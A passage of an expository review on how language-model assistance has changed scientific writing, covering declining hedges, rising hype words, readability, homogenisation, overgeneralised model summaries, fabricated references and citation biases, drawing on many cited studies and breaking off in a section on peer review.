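*SciZoom* covers 44,946 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at four large conferences on machine learning and language processing. It counts ten hedging words, including "may", "could" and "suggest", in the papers' abstracts. After ChatGPT's release, their combined frequency fell 23%, from 1.88 to 1.45 per thousand words, while seven assertive words, such as "demonstrate" and "outperform", stayed at about 9.3 per thousand. The abstracts average 177 words, so the fall in hedging is small in absolute terms, from about one hedge in every three abstracts to one in every four.

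The team takes the pattern as a sign of LLM use. They reason that a change in research norms would have made assertive words more common as hedges became rarer. I find this argument weak because "achieve" and "outperform" are mostly used to report results and are poor evidence of an author's confidence. Also, in engineering abstracts from the same years, hedges did become rarer while boosters became more common.

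*What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (Cokyasar, 2026) covers 1.84 million articles from 256 engineering journals, about two thirds of them with usable abstracts. For each measure, Cokyasar fitted a trend to the years from 2015 to November 2022, extended it, and compared it with articles from March 2023 to the end of 2025. Hedges in abstracts were 13% below the projection and boosters 20% above it. This is better evidence than a plain before-and-after comparison, where an old, slow decline would look new.

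Cokyasar also measured the full text of 12,866 articles, weighted to represent the whole collection. Hedges in the body of the articles showed no clear change, going from 27.9 to 28.5 per 10,000 words, while boosters rose by 17%. This part of the study is a simple before-and-after comparison, so it could miss a small effect. If the result holds, abstracts now hedge less while the articles behind them hedge about as much as before. An abstract might state that a treatment works when the discussion only suggests that it may, and many people read only the abstract.

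*Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* looks for a more direct link between the decline in hedging and LLM-assisted text. It counts hedges per sentence in 149,452 abstracts published since 2000 and finds a pronounced drop from about 2024. The drop was concentrated in 1,701 abstracts from 2024 and 2025 that contain at least two common and two rare marker words, a combination found in fewer than 1% of abstracts before 2023. Hedging fell less in the other abstracts.

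This evidence is weaker than it looks because the selection is partly circular. One common marker word, "demonstrate", is also a booster. Authors write "the results demonstrate" in place of "the results suggest", so picking abstracts that contain "demonstrate" tends to pick confident ones, whoever wrote them.

### Where hedging has not declined

Medicine may be an exception to the decline in hedging. In *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era*, Hubarava and Ineichen (2026) tested whether language trends in 638,937 preprint abstracts, dating up to April 2026, changed after November 2022. The trend in hedging turned downwards in arXiv papers on artificial intelligence, statistics and quantitative biology. It turned upwards in medRxiv, a server for medical preprints, where words of certainty and emphasis also became more common. They conclude that there was no universal shift towards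 assertiveness.

The medical result has a weak baseline. The medRxiv records start in June 2019, so most of the period before ChatGPT falls within the Covid pandemic, when many of the preprints there were about Covid. The return of papers on other medical topics could have changed the trend even if researchers had not used language models.

| Text | Hedges | Boosters or similar words |
|---|---|---|
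| Machine learning abstracts, to 2025 | 23% lower than before | No change |
| Engineering abstracts, to 2025 | 13% below trend | 20% above trend |
| Engineering articles, main text, to 2025 | No clear change | 17% higher than before |
| arXiv abstracts in three fields, to April 2026 | Trend turned down | Trend turned up only in statistics |
| medRxiv abstracts, to April 2026 | Trend turned up | Trend turned up |

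These counts leave out the social sciences and humanities. The best long series for those fields stops in 2020, so it shows how much hedging had changed without chatbots.

### Sixty years of decline before ChatGPT

*"We find that…" Changing patterns of epistemic positioning in research writing* gives the number of hedges per 10,000 words in research articles from four fields:

| Field | 1960 | 1990 | 2020 |
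|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 143.8 | 125.2 | 88.1 |
| History | 132.6 | 114.2 | 84.3 |
| Mechanical engineering | 126.7 | 84.6 | 78.1 |
| Physics | 117.9 | 78.5 | 70.6 |

Hedging fell by between 36% and 40% in each field over sixty years. In education and history, most of the decline came after 1990. A further decline in those two fields since 2022 would therefore be evidence of LLM use only if it was clearly faster than the earlier one.

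*Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) describes a study by Yao and colleagues of 2,652 articles published in *Science* between 1997 and 2021. Hedges also became rarer there, according to *Scientific publications that use promotional language in the abstract receive more citations and public attention*, which cites another study of biochemistry articles in which hedges became less common and boosters more common.

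The long-term decline in hedging is too slow to explain the recent fall in abstracts. Education had the fastest decline of the four fields after 1990, at a little over 1% a year. At that pace, three years would account for only three or four percentage points of the 23% drop in machine learning. Hedging in mechanical engineering articles fell by only 8% between 1990 and 2020, whereas hedging in engineering abstracts fell to 13% below its own trend within three years. The comparison is rough because the studies used different word lists and kinds of text, but the difference in speed is large.

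### Promotional words

Promotional language has also been growing for decades. *Shifting norms in scholarly publications* (Cunningham, Smyth and Smyth, 2025) cites a study of 2.4 million abstracts from biomedical research funded by the US National Institutes of Health, in which promotional adjectives became significantly more common between 1985 and 2020. Another study, of 25 million PubMed abstracts from 1974 to 2014, found that positive words had increased relative to neutral and negative ones.

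Papers with promotional language in the abstract get more citations and public attention, according to the title of *Scientific publications that use promotional language*.

Cunningham and colleagues extended the count to 17 million journal articles in 23 fields, published from 2000 to 2024, using a list of 139 hype words that included "novel", "innovative" and "promising". Use of these words rose in all 23 fields, and the rise became much steeper from 2023. Business papers had the most hype for most of that time, until computer science overtook them. Some words on the list, such as "significant" and "effective", often just describe a result, so the count overstates the level of hype. This doesn't explain why the level rose faster after 2022.

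To test whether AI use was associated with hype, the researchers scored each abstract by how often it used any of 300 words typical of model-written text. In computer science, mathematics, medicine and physics, the quarter of abstracts with the highest scores contained about 30% more hype than the quarter with the lowest.

Some of that 30% probably comes from the method itself. "Groundbreaking" is among the ten words most typical of model text and is also promotional, so sorting abstracts by AI score partly sorts them by hype. Running the same comparison on papers from 2019, before ChatGPT was released, would show how much of the difference has nothing to do with AI. Cunningham and colleagues made this comparison only for the later period.

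Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Linguistic Shifts in Academic Writing*, studied 823,798 arXiv abstracts in computer science, physics and mathematics from 2014 to 2023. They found that words LLMs prefer had become much more common and that abstracts had become more emotional in tone, as measured by sentiment scores. The change was largest in computer science and smallest in mathematics.

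Times Higher Education's *AI's hyperbole 'making journal abstracts harder to read'* (2025) cited "unprecedented" and "exceptional" from the study as examples of grandiose language. It also reported that the use of adjectives typical of LLM writing, such as "seamless" and "distinctive", rose by about 40% in computer science within months of ChatGPT's release.

The headline about hyperbole fits only some of the words that became more common, which also include "herein", "thereby" and "primarily". If anything, "primarily" limits a claim. The data end after ChatGPT's first year, when far fewer authors used it than do now. Chengzhi Zhang, one of the researchers, told Times Higher Education that LLMs do academic writing more good than harm, but that authors who rely on them too much could lose their personal style.

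Neither study extends the earlier trend in hype to measure how far recent levels exceed it, as Cokyasar did for boosters. Hype has risen faster since 2023, so language models have probably added to it, but how much is still unknown.

### Longer words and simpler sentences

Most studies of whole collections can't tell which papers had a model's help. The researchers behind *Lexical Diffusion* got around this by relying on disclosure. They took 633 original articles that the journal *Ophthalmology Science* published between January 2024 and May 2026. In 28 of them, the authors stated that they had used AI tools for writing. The researchers compared the discussion sections of the two groups using the Flesch Reading Ease score, in which a higher number means easier text:

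score = 206.835 − 84.6 × (syllables per word) − 1.015 × (words per sentence)

The median Flesch reading ease score was 12.0 for articles that disclosed help from a language model and 21.6 for the others, where a lower score means harder text. Sentences were about 22.6 words long in both groups, but the assisted articles used longer words. The typical difference was 0.11 syllables per word, which lowers the score by 84.6 × 0.11, or 9.3 points. The typical difference in scores was 8.5 points, so word length accounts for essentially all of it.

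The researchers also drew comparison groups a thousand times, matching them by year and by whether the first author worked in an English-speaking country. The average difference was still 7.4 points.

With only 28 articles from one journal, the result could depend on who chose to disclose AI use. Eye specialists use long technical terms, and the researchers didn't adjust for subspecialty. They also had no drafts from before the AI editing, so they can't show that the tools lengthened the words. Some of the 605 other articles probably had undisclosed AI help, which would make the difference look smaller than it is.

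Larger collections changed in the same way. The share of words with nine or more letters in engineering abstracts was 11% above its trend. Hubarava and Ineichen found that the reading grade of abstracts rose after 2022 in all four fields they studied. In the three arXiv fields, longer words accounted for 80% to 94% of the rise. Sentence structure, however, became simpler, with fewer phrases and clauses nested inside other clauses. *Linguistic shifts in dental scientific writing in the large language model era* also reports measurable changes in style in all six dental journals it covers.

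A readability formula only counts syllables and words, so a lower score doesn't prove that a paper is harder to read. Miletić and Falk studied 37,760 computational linguistics papers, comparing those from 2020 to 2022 with those from mid-2023 to the end of 2024. In the later papers, "utilize" became more common relative to "use", "comprehensive" relative to "good" and "subsequently" relative to "then". These longer words lower a text's readability score.

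Twenty experts compared original passages with GPT-3.5's revisions and preferred the revisions by a modest 0.38 standard deviations for clarity and 0.26 for excitement. Words like "utilize" evidently don't trouble specialists. The comparison doesn't show how the same prose reads to nurses or journalists, who may need plain words more.

The five raters Miletić and Falk interviewed afterwards were generally negative about LLM writing, although the raters as a group had preferred it. Some of the dislike of AI prose may therefore come from knowing or suspecting that AI wrote it.

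### Whether papers are becoming more alike

Stock phrases have spread quickly in machine learning abstracts. In the *SciZoom* collection, "existing methods often" appeared in 10 abstracts before ChatGPT and 174 afterwards, a tenfold increase as a share of abstracts. "Novel framework that" became eight times as common. Even so, the phrases now appear in only 0.6% and 1.2% of abstracts, respectively. These increases show that phrasing is changing, but they are weak evidence that whole abstracts now sound alike.

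Experiments suggest that models could make texts more alike. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of 44 years of papers from a human-computer interaction conference, reviews several of these experiments. In one, argumentative essays became less diverse when people wrote them with a model. In another, ideas from a model made individual stories better but made the stories as a group more similar. Models could therefore help individual writers while making the literature less varied.

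*Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) reports that authors' first languages (L1s) also left weaker traces in English abstracts after the arrival of LLMs than before. When the researchers had one model rewrite every abstract, the traces weakened by more than they had between the two periods. The researchers regard this as an upper limit, because real authors use various models and seldom have them rewrite everything.

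Losing an accent does little harm to objectivity, since an accent carries no evidence about the result. It would be more worrying if papers were coming to make the same points. Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026), in *More of the same?*, tested for this in about 26,000 full papers from eight fields, including medicine, psychology and chemistry:

1. For each field and each year from 2015 to 2025, they took 300 papers and compared them with 3,000 papers from the preceding five years. The number stayed fixed, so the growth of the literature couldn't create more matches.
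2. They cut the papers into passages of 160 words and used a language model to turn each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
3. They counted two passages as a match if their meanings were very close and they shared at least six distinctive terms. They excluded passages with an identical run of five words, and papers with an author in common.

The average share of a paper's text that matched recent work rose from 0.43% in 2015–2020 to 1.34% in 2025. The increase came mainly from more papers having a matching passage, and by 2025 a quarter of papers had at least one. The researchers detected a citation between the two papers in only about 5% of matched pairs. The share of matching text also rose in a second database, Europe PMC, where it roughly doubled.

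Doron-Arad and Mossel then had an LLM judge whether matched passages expressed the same scientific idea. This identified 155 such pairs across 2015–2020 and 139 in 2025 alone. This is the best evidence here that the similarity extends to ideas as well as wording, though it concerns single passages, not a paper's main contribution. The overlap is also small, since almost 99% of the text in a 2025 paper had no match in the sample of earlier work.

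The increase began in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Doron-Arad and Mossel suggest that LLMs may be speeding up a convergence already helped along by electronic access, which draws researchers to the same papers, and by norms that reward familiar framing. Their data can't separate these causes.

Papers can become more similar to one another even as each uses a wider vocabulary, if their authors choose words from the same stock. In engineering abstracts, the number of different words per hundred rose 4% above trend, and in civil engineering a long decline in variety reversed in 2024. Computational linguistics showed the opposite change.

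### How much of the change comes from models

A before-and-after comparison mixes the effect of language models with changes in where papers appear, what they are about and who writes them. *SciZoom* has papers from two of its four conferences only from 2023 onwards, so some of the fall in hedging could come from those conferences' conventions. But hedging also fell by 31% at NeurIPS and 21% at ICLR, the two conferences with papers from both periods.

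A change of topic is harder to rule out as an explanation, since many machine learning researchers have moved to studying language models, and *SciZoom* doesn't adjust for this. Hubarava and Ineichen sorted the abstracts in their sample by topic and found similar changes in style in topics unrelated to language models, so one fast-growing subject is unlikely to explain the general pattern.

The mix of authors could affect hedging in particular. One comparison of applied linguistics articles, cited in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, found more hedges in German than in Chinese. If authors carry such habits into English, a growing share of papers from China would lower the number of hedges even if no one used language models. Cokyasar also names the growth of non-native authorship as a possible cause. However, such a gradual change would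 mostly be part of the earlier trend, so it would explain little of the gap between that trend and what authors wrote.

Another check is to pretend that ChatGPT came out earlier and see whether the method still finds a break. When Cokyasar did this with three false dates, marker words rose 4% to 7% above trend, compared with 82% for the real date. Cokyasar reports this test only for marker words, not for hedges. Hubarava and Ineichen ran a similar test on 20 combinations of measure and field, and the real date gave the biggest change in 19. Earlier dates often showed some drift too, so part of the change began before ChatGPT's release.

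Miletić and Falk made the most direct check by comparing changes in real papers with GPT-3.5's rewrites of older passages. Words such as "utilize" rose in both, which points to models as a cause. But the feature that best distinguished newer real papers from older ones was the frequency of very common words such as "the" and "of". These words became more common in real papers but less common in the rewrites, so something other than models must have caused that change.

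Language models probably caused much of the fall in hedging in abstracts. The fall was fast, it came after 2022, and it matches experiments in which models deleted hedges when asked to make paragraphs more polished and compelling. If models had helped with half of the engineering abstracts and the rest had not changed, the assisted abstracts would have had to lose about a quarter of their hedges to account for the fall.

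Losing hedges doesn't in itself make the abstracts less objective, because a missing hedge is a fault only where the evidence was uncertain. If a model replaces a "may" in the Recife abstract with the measured difference, the text becomes more accurate, but a word count shows the same loss as when the model deletes the "may" and overstates the trial's findings. The count also includes the "may" in "patients may choose either treatment", which grants permission.

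None of these studies compared claims with the results behind them. They show that authors express less doubt in abstracts than they used to, which is a reason to suspect more overclaiming but doesn't measure it. To measure it, experts in the field would have to check a sample of claims from before and after 2022 against each paper's data, without knowing when the paper came out.

Nearly all of these papers also predate the models of late 2026. The machine learning and engineering collections end in 2025, and the preprints and ophthalmology articles end in spring 2026. Hedging in engineering abstracts was still falling in the second half of 2025, but it could rise as authors move to models such as GPT-6 Astra, which adds many caveats when asked to prepare a paragraph for peer review. Such a rise would not mean that authors had become more careful, because the students who checked a sample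 of caveats from recent models found most of them redundant.

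## Errors in how papers report earlier research

Papers also describe earlier research, mostly in the introduction and discussion, and authors now ask models to summarise it and suggest references. A model can overstate what a paper found, cite a paper that doesn't exist, or keep recommending papers that are already famous. Overstated findings probably do more damage than invented papers, though invented papers have had most of the attention.

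### How a model produces a summary or a reference

A language model writes a summary a word or part of a word at a time, choosing a likely continuation of the source, the request and the text it has already produced, without checking off each of the source's claims. Suppose the Recife team asks for a summary of an earlier trial, which reported that "among 90 adults with raised readings, eight weeks of evening walking was followed by lower systolic pressure". The model might write "evening walking lowers blood pressure". This sentence is fluent and on topic, and nothing in it shows that the model left out the 90 adults and the eight weeks.

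Without a search engine, a model writes references the same way it writes other text. The most famous papers appear in thousands of reference lists, so the model tends to produce the right author, title and year together. For a little-known paper, it has few examples to draw on and fills the gaps with plausible details, such as a real researcher's name and a title that suits the topic.

*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) asked ten models for references in four fields, without letting them search, and looked up the resulting 69,557 references in three databases. The share that Naser couldn't confirm ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5 mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. These rates are too high because they include references that nearly matched a real paper. A model with web access checked 75 of these near matches and found 71 to be genuine. If near matches count as real, the range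 is 9.3% to 23.8%. About three quarters of the remaining references were corrupted versions of real titles, and one in seven resembled nothing in the databases.

Two of Naser's results fit the idea that models rebuild references from memory. All ten models did worse when asked for "recent and influential" work than for "seminal and foundational" work, which has had more time to appear in their training text. Real references were also more likely than invented ones to recur when Naser repeated a request. A reference that a model gave in only one of three attempts had a 29% chance of being real, compared with 89% for one it gave at least twice.

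A model connected to a search engine can write from documents the search has found. That removes the main cause of invented papers, but the model still has to put the findings into words.

### Summaries that claim too much

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. The models included DeepSeek and several versions of GPT, Claude and Llama. Most of the summaries were of 200 abstracts, half from leading medical journals and half from journals such as *Nature* and *Science*.

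Two researchers marked each text as "generalized" if its conclusions did at least one of these things:

- They described a result as true of a whole category, as in "parental warmth is protective", without saying how many people or which ones.
- They reported it in the present tense, where the past tense would tie it to the people studied.
- They recommended an action.

A third researcher, who didn't know which texts came from a model, marked 100 of them and agreed closely with the other two. One in five of the medical abstracts already contained a generalized conclusion. The table gives, for three kinds of request, the share of models' summaries of those abstracts that contained one.

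| Writer | Plain request | "Step by step" | "Do not introduce any inaccuracies" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | – | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 37% | 46% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 75% | 80% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | – | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 76% | 93% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 68% | 87% |
| Claude 2 | 19% | – | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 39% | 24% |
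| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | – | – |

Asking for accuracy made generalized conclusions more likely in every model that got the request except Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and roughly doubled the odds overall. Nobody knows why. But GPT-6 Astra weakened many claims when asked for scientific accuracy, so the effect evidently depends on the model and the task. Setting the model's "temperature", which controls how random its word choices are, to zero was a more reliable remedy. This cut the odds of a generalized conclusion by 76%, but ordinary chat windows don't offer the setting.

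The comparison with human writers used 100 full medical articles that experts had already summarised for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The experts' summaries were not measurably broader than the articles. The odds of a summary containing a generalized conclusion were nearly five times as high for the models as for the experts. But the comparison included only GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, and not the Claude models, which had stayed closest to the originals when summarising abstracts. The human writers were also specialists writing for other specialists, and a university press office might have overgeneralized more.

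The definition of a generalized summary is strict enough to include one that turns "coffee did not increase" into "coffee does not increase", and even one that says "the study suggests that walking lowers blood pressure", although it contains a hedge. Some of these changes would mislead nobody, but others matter a great deal. One abstract concluded that two weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, and Llama 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option". Readers of that summary would not learn that the trial lasted half a year. Peters and Chin-Yee judged only whether the broader conclusions went beyond the source, not whether they were true, and this is the right test for someone who asked for a summary.

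Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that training partly causes these errors. Companies adjust their models using people's ratings of the answers, and raters may prefer a confident, widely applicable answer to a precise and cautious one. Peters and Chin-Yee didn't test this, but it would explain why several newer models did worse than older ones.

### Whether newer models still do it

Nobody seems to have repeated this test on 2026 models, so the evidence on them comes from related experiments. In the most relevant, by Belem and colleagues, most models tended to make claims firmer, though GPT-5.4 leaned towards caution.

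In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), ratings of faithfulness to the source differed significantly between human summaries and those by each of five models, from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Qwen and Kimi families. The researchers then had the models write an abstract for a paper the team had not yet published, which none of the models could have seen in training. They checked every claim against the text and found errors in the abstracts.

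The most encouraging result comes from *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), in which models answered questions about papers on microbes and cancer. In 75 answers each, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro neither invented nor distorted anything, while the smaller GPT-5 Nano did so seven times and Gemini 2.5 Flash twice. But all four models left out details that the experts had included, each in at least 64 of its 75 answers. This makes the result less encouraging, because overgeneralising is largely a matter of leaving out details, such as the words "in 90 adults" in a summary of a study.

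The fault therefore persists in at least some recent models, though it is probably smaller in the best ones. The newest GPT models may err towards caution. In *Generics in science communication* (2026), laypeople, scientists, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 rated how widely the same findings applied when worded as general truths, in the past tense or with hedges. According to its title, their interpretations didn't match, so an author who finds a model's summary suitably modest can't assume that readers will agree.

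### When a model has only the abstract

Many journal articles are behind paywalls, so a model may have had access only to a study's abstract, whether in training or through a search. Thelwall's *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, from May 2026, investigates whether this would make a model too sure of the findings. Thelwall gave the full text of articles from eight MDPI journals to GPT-OSS 120B, which OpenAI lets anyone download. The model identified each article's main result, then scored from 1 to 10 how strongly the authors claimed it in the abstract, the discussion and the conclusions. About 14,000 articles received all three scores.

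Claims were weakest in the discussion in six of the eight journals, those covering farming, electronics, mathematics, health care, chemistry and sustainability. In most of these, the difference from the abstract was statistically significant. In the humanities and social science journals, claims were about equally strong throughout and weaker overall than in the other six. Claims were strongest overall in the mathematical journal, *Fractal and Fractional*, perhaps because proven results need little hedging. So a model that reads only abstracts would be most likely to overstate findings in the natural sciences, technology and health.

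That conclusion is a prediction, since Thelwall's model always read the whole article and never summarised from the abstract alone. The scores also come from one model, and nobody compared them with human judgements. Thelwall reasonably argues that the model's interpretation of the text is what matters here, but another model might interpret it differently. The result does agree with the engineering articles in which hedges became rarer in abstracts but not in the main text.

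Errors can also add up when a paper's abstract overstates its discussion section and a model's summary then overstates the abstract. Nobody has yet measured their combined effect.

### References to papers that don't exist

Invented references are much easier to count, because a paper either exists or it doesn't. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues published an audit of nearly 2.5 million open-access biomedical papers in *The Lancet* in May 2026. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes how it worked:

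1. For each reference with a PubMed identifier, a number that points to one paper's record, a program fetched the record and compared it with the details in the reference.
2. When they didn't match, the program applied filters to remove false alarms. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) adds that the team used AI to set aside harmless differences such as shortened titles.
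3. The program then searched for the reference in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. The team counted it as fabricated only if none of them had it. A real paper with the wrong identifier counted as an ordinary error.

The team found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. In 2023 about one paper in 2,828 had at least one. By 2025 the rate had risen to one paper in 458, and among papers from January and most of February 2026 it was one in 277. Review articles, which summarize earlier research, had a rate 57% higher than other papers. In the worst example that CIDRAP describes, a 2025 paper on a type of urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references checked were false and carried the names of real urologists.

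The team estimates that 91% of the references the audit flagged really were false. It didn't estimate how many false references the audit missed, as Practical Neurology notes, and it couldn't determine the cause in any one case. Some of the papers looked like the work of paper mills, businesses that sell manuscripts to authors.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, took 111 million references from 2.5 million papers on the preprint servers arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN (social science) and in PubMed Central. They searched for each title in Semantic Scholar, OpenAlex and finally Google Scholar. Some titles always fail to match because of typing errors or obscure sources, and that share was stable until late 2022. The researchers attributed any rise above it to language models, without judging single references.

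By August 2025, the excess of invented references was 0.21% of all references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN. If the trend held to the end of the year, the four collections would have gained about 147,000 invented references in 2025. The steepest rise began in mid-2024, well after authors had started polishing text with ChatGPT. The researchers suggest that tools that search the web and assemble references automatically may explain the delay. Fields with more signs of model-written text also had more invented references, though the correlation was moderate (0.44).

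Both teams studied PubMed Central, but their results differ widely. At the end of 2025 the Topaz audit was finding about 51 fabricated references per 10,000 papers. With some 39 checked references per paper, that is roughly 0.013% of references, a twentieth of the figure from Zhao and colleagues. The main reason is probably that the audit skipped references without a PubMed identifier, which were 23% of the total according to HealthDay (2026). Invented papers have no PubMed record, so most references to them were probably skipped. The higher estimate seems closer to the truth, although it would also count real sources missing from the databases if authors had begun to cite more of them after 2022.

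Invented references have also increased in conference papers. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found nearly 300 papers with at least one non-existent reference at three language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025. Half of these papers were from the most recent conference. Boguslawski et al. (2026), in *Testing Our Foundations*, confirmed 30 invented references in research on computing education. At that field's SIGCSE conference, the number rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

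Zhao and colleagues found that the growth in unmatched references came mainly from papers with only a small proportion of them, so a few careless authors can't account for all of it. Researchers whose papers contained unmatched references tended to have published less before 2023 and to work alone or in small teams, where fewer people would notice an unfamiliar reference.

Most invented references survive moderation and publication. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of non-existent references submitted to arXiv passed its moderators, who don't set out to check reference lists. They also compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references with the published versions, and found that 85.3% of the invented references remained. The rate was similar in journals of middling and fairly high impact. Topaz's team wants publishers to check references automatically before peer review,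 to screen papers already in print, and to correct or retract those whose conclusions depend on a false reference. Some venues have begun to impose penalties, including bans. Badalova and Mayr (2026) report in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* that the organisers of ACL 2026, a language-processing conference, found citations to non-existent work in more than 100 accepted papers when they checked the final versions.

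### Which papers get cited, and in what tone

A reference list can misrepresent a field even when every paper in it exists. In *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?*, Algaba, Holst and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o the titles and abstracts of 10,000 papers and asked for as many references as each paper had cited. Fewer than half of the suggested references existed. Of those that did, about 90% were among the 10% most cited in their field and year, and over 60% were in the top 1%, more than twice the share in the papers' real lists. The ten models in Naser's study also tended to suggest highly cited papers. The median real paper they suggested had between 359 and 1,133 citations, in fields where the typical paper has 50 to 100.

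It is less clear that models favour recent work. GPT-4o's suggested references looked more recent than the authors' own only because the invented ones had recent dates. The real ones had the same median year as the authors' references. *Citing Less Critically* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that later models lean towards older work. The researchers removed each sentence containing a citation from 1,746 language-processing papers. Six models then wrote replacement sentences citing real papers, given the paper's title and the sentences on either side. When a model wrote a critical sentence, the work it cited was on average 1.6 to 3.3 years older than the work people criticised. The difference remained when the researchers considered only papers old enough for the models to have been trained on.

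Nobody seems to have tested directly whether models prefer work written in English. The nearest evidence is about countries, and it is mixed. *Who Gets Recommended?* (2025) found that models recommended artificial intelligence papers by researchers from rich and developing countries in about the usual proportions. But Naser cites a study by Mugaanyi and colleagues in which models invented more than 80% of references for requests about lower-income countries. These findings don't contradict each other, because a model could treat authors evenly and still lack information about research on poorer places. The models Naser tested also favoured open-access papers, which made up 77% to 92% of their real references, compared with about half of the literature.

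Liu and colleagues also found that the models criticised earlier work less often than people did. A second model sorted the citations by tone, and its labels agreed moderately well with those of human annotators. People disputed the cited work or contrasted it with their own in 19% of cases, compared with 11% to 17% for the six models. Where a person had written a critical sentence, the model's replacement was critical in 35% to 51% of cases and endorsed the cited work in 12% to 31%. Live web search made almost no difference to GPT-5.1's tone.

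These models were not given the author's objections to the earlier paper, so a real author's notes might well reduce the effect. But the setup is close to asking a chatbot to write a related-work paragraph. This bias affects openness to criticism more directly than any other citation bias, because a reader who sees only approving citations won't learn that anyone disagreed.

Human citations are biased too. Among the citations that Liu and colleagues could trace through networks of co-authors, about 7% to 10% of those chosen by people were to themselves or direct collaborators, compared with at most 1.6% of those chosen by models. Using a model could make a reference list fairer in that respect. Health informatics papers written with a model's help also cited work from more subjects. But models strongly favour famous work, and even the references they invent tend to credit established researchers.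 When Zhao and colleagues could match a name on an invented reference to a real person, that person had 58% more citations than the researchers credited on comparable real references.

### Human error, checking tools and the greatest harm

Researchers misreported earlier work long before chatbots existed. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (2026) reports an estimate, based on manual checks, that 25.4% of citations misrepresented their source in some way and 11.9% contained a major error. That major-error rate is about forty times the rate of invented references in PubMed Central in August 2025. A fair test of a model has to compare its accuracy with this record rather than with perfect accuracy.

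Invented references are also the easiest fault for software to catch, although current tools raise many false alarms. Badalova and Mayr tested five of these tools on 104 references from three documents. They had already checked every reference by hand and found problems in 33, some of which were invented and others of which had wrong details.

| Tool | Problem references caught, of 33 | Sound references wrongly flagged, of 71 |
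|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

If RefChecker performed as it did here, an editor who ran it on a paper with 50 sound references would get about 25 false warnings. The test is small, and some of the errors came from faulty PDF reading, which developers can fix. A harder problem is that invented papers are entering the databases themselves. Google Scholar creates an entry for a work that other papers cite even if it has no copy of the work, and Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of such entries for papers that don't exist. Each paper that repeats a false reference makes it look more genuine to people who search for it.

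Overstated summaries of real papers probably do the most harm to objectivity. A reference checker will pass them because the paper exists and the citation details are correct. ChatGPT-4o broadened the conclusions of 48 of the 100 medical abstracts and narrowed those of 3, so the errors won't cancel out when an author combines twenty summaries into a paragraph about the state of a field. An invented reference is worse in any single case because it has no evidence behind it, but a reader who tries to look it up will soon become suspicious. With an overstated summary, the reader has to open the paper and read past the abstract to discover that "evening walking lowers blood pressure" rests on an eight-week study of 90 people.

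Researchers have measured overstatement in models' summaries and misreporting in human writing, but not whether LLM-assisted papers misreport their sources more often than other papers do. LLM-assisted papers might even do so less often. An author can give a model the full text of a source and ask whether a sentence describes it fairly, including whether it leaves out anything important. A model that answers 75 questions about papers without a distortion could be very useful for this.

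## How reviewers respond to fluent text

Peer review should catch overstated claims and misreported sources before publication. But reviewers are busy and usually see only the manuscript, so they have long treated the quality of its writing as a clue to the quality of the research. Language models make that clue less reliable, and some reviewers now also use them to write their reviews.

### Why good writing counted as evidence

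Fluent writing is a sign of good research only if it is harder to produce when the research is bad. People who understand their analysis can usually explain it, and people who don't tend to be vague. Good prose also used to take weeks, so an author who spent that time had probably been careful with the measurements too. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025, *Science*) call precise writing a "very imperfect" proxy for the care behind a project. They add that papers in clear but complex language seem stronger to readers and get more citations.

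A journal might receive the Recife trial and a second trial of evening walks, in which the participants chose their own group. The second trial is much weaker evidence, because people who choose to walk may differ from those who don't. Its manuscript might once have been muddled enough to alert an editor. After a model has polished both papers, they read equally well, and an editor has to study the Methods sections to see which trial is stronger. A careful reviewer would do that anyway, so the polishing mainly harms quick decisions, such as whether to send a paper out for review.

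### More papers from authors who use models

When fluency is a weaker clue to a paper's quality, reviewers have to do more reading, and there also seems to be more to read. Kusumegi and colleagues collected preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024, including 1.2 million on arXiv, 221,000 on bioRxiv and several hundred thousand on SSRN. To find the LLM-assisted ones, they applied the mixture method of Liang, Zhang and colleagues to each abstract, using GPT-3.5 rewrites of 2022 abstracts as the sample of model text. They counted an abstract as assisted if the estimated share of model text was above 10%.

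They then followed authors who had posted at least four papers between 2018 and 2021, counting an author as an "adopter" from the month of their first assisted paper. They compared each adopter's monthly output before and after that date with the output of authors who never posted an assisted paper. They left core AI research out of the main analysis because it was growing fast for other reasons.

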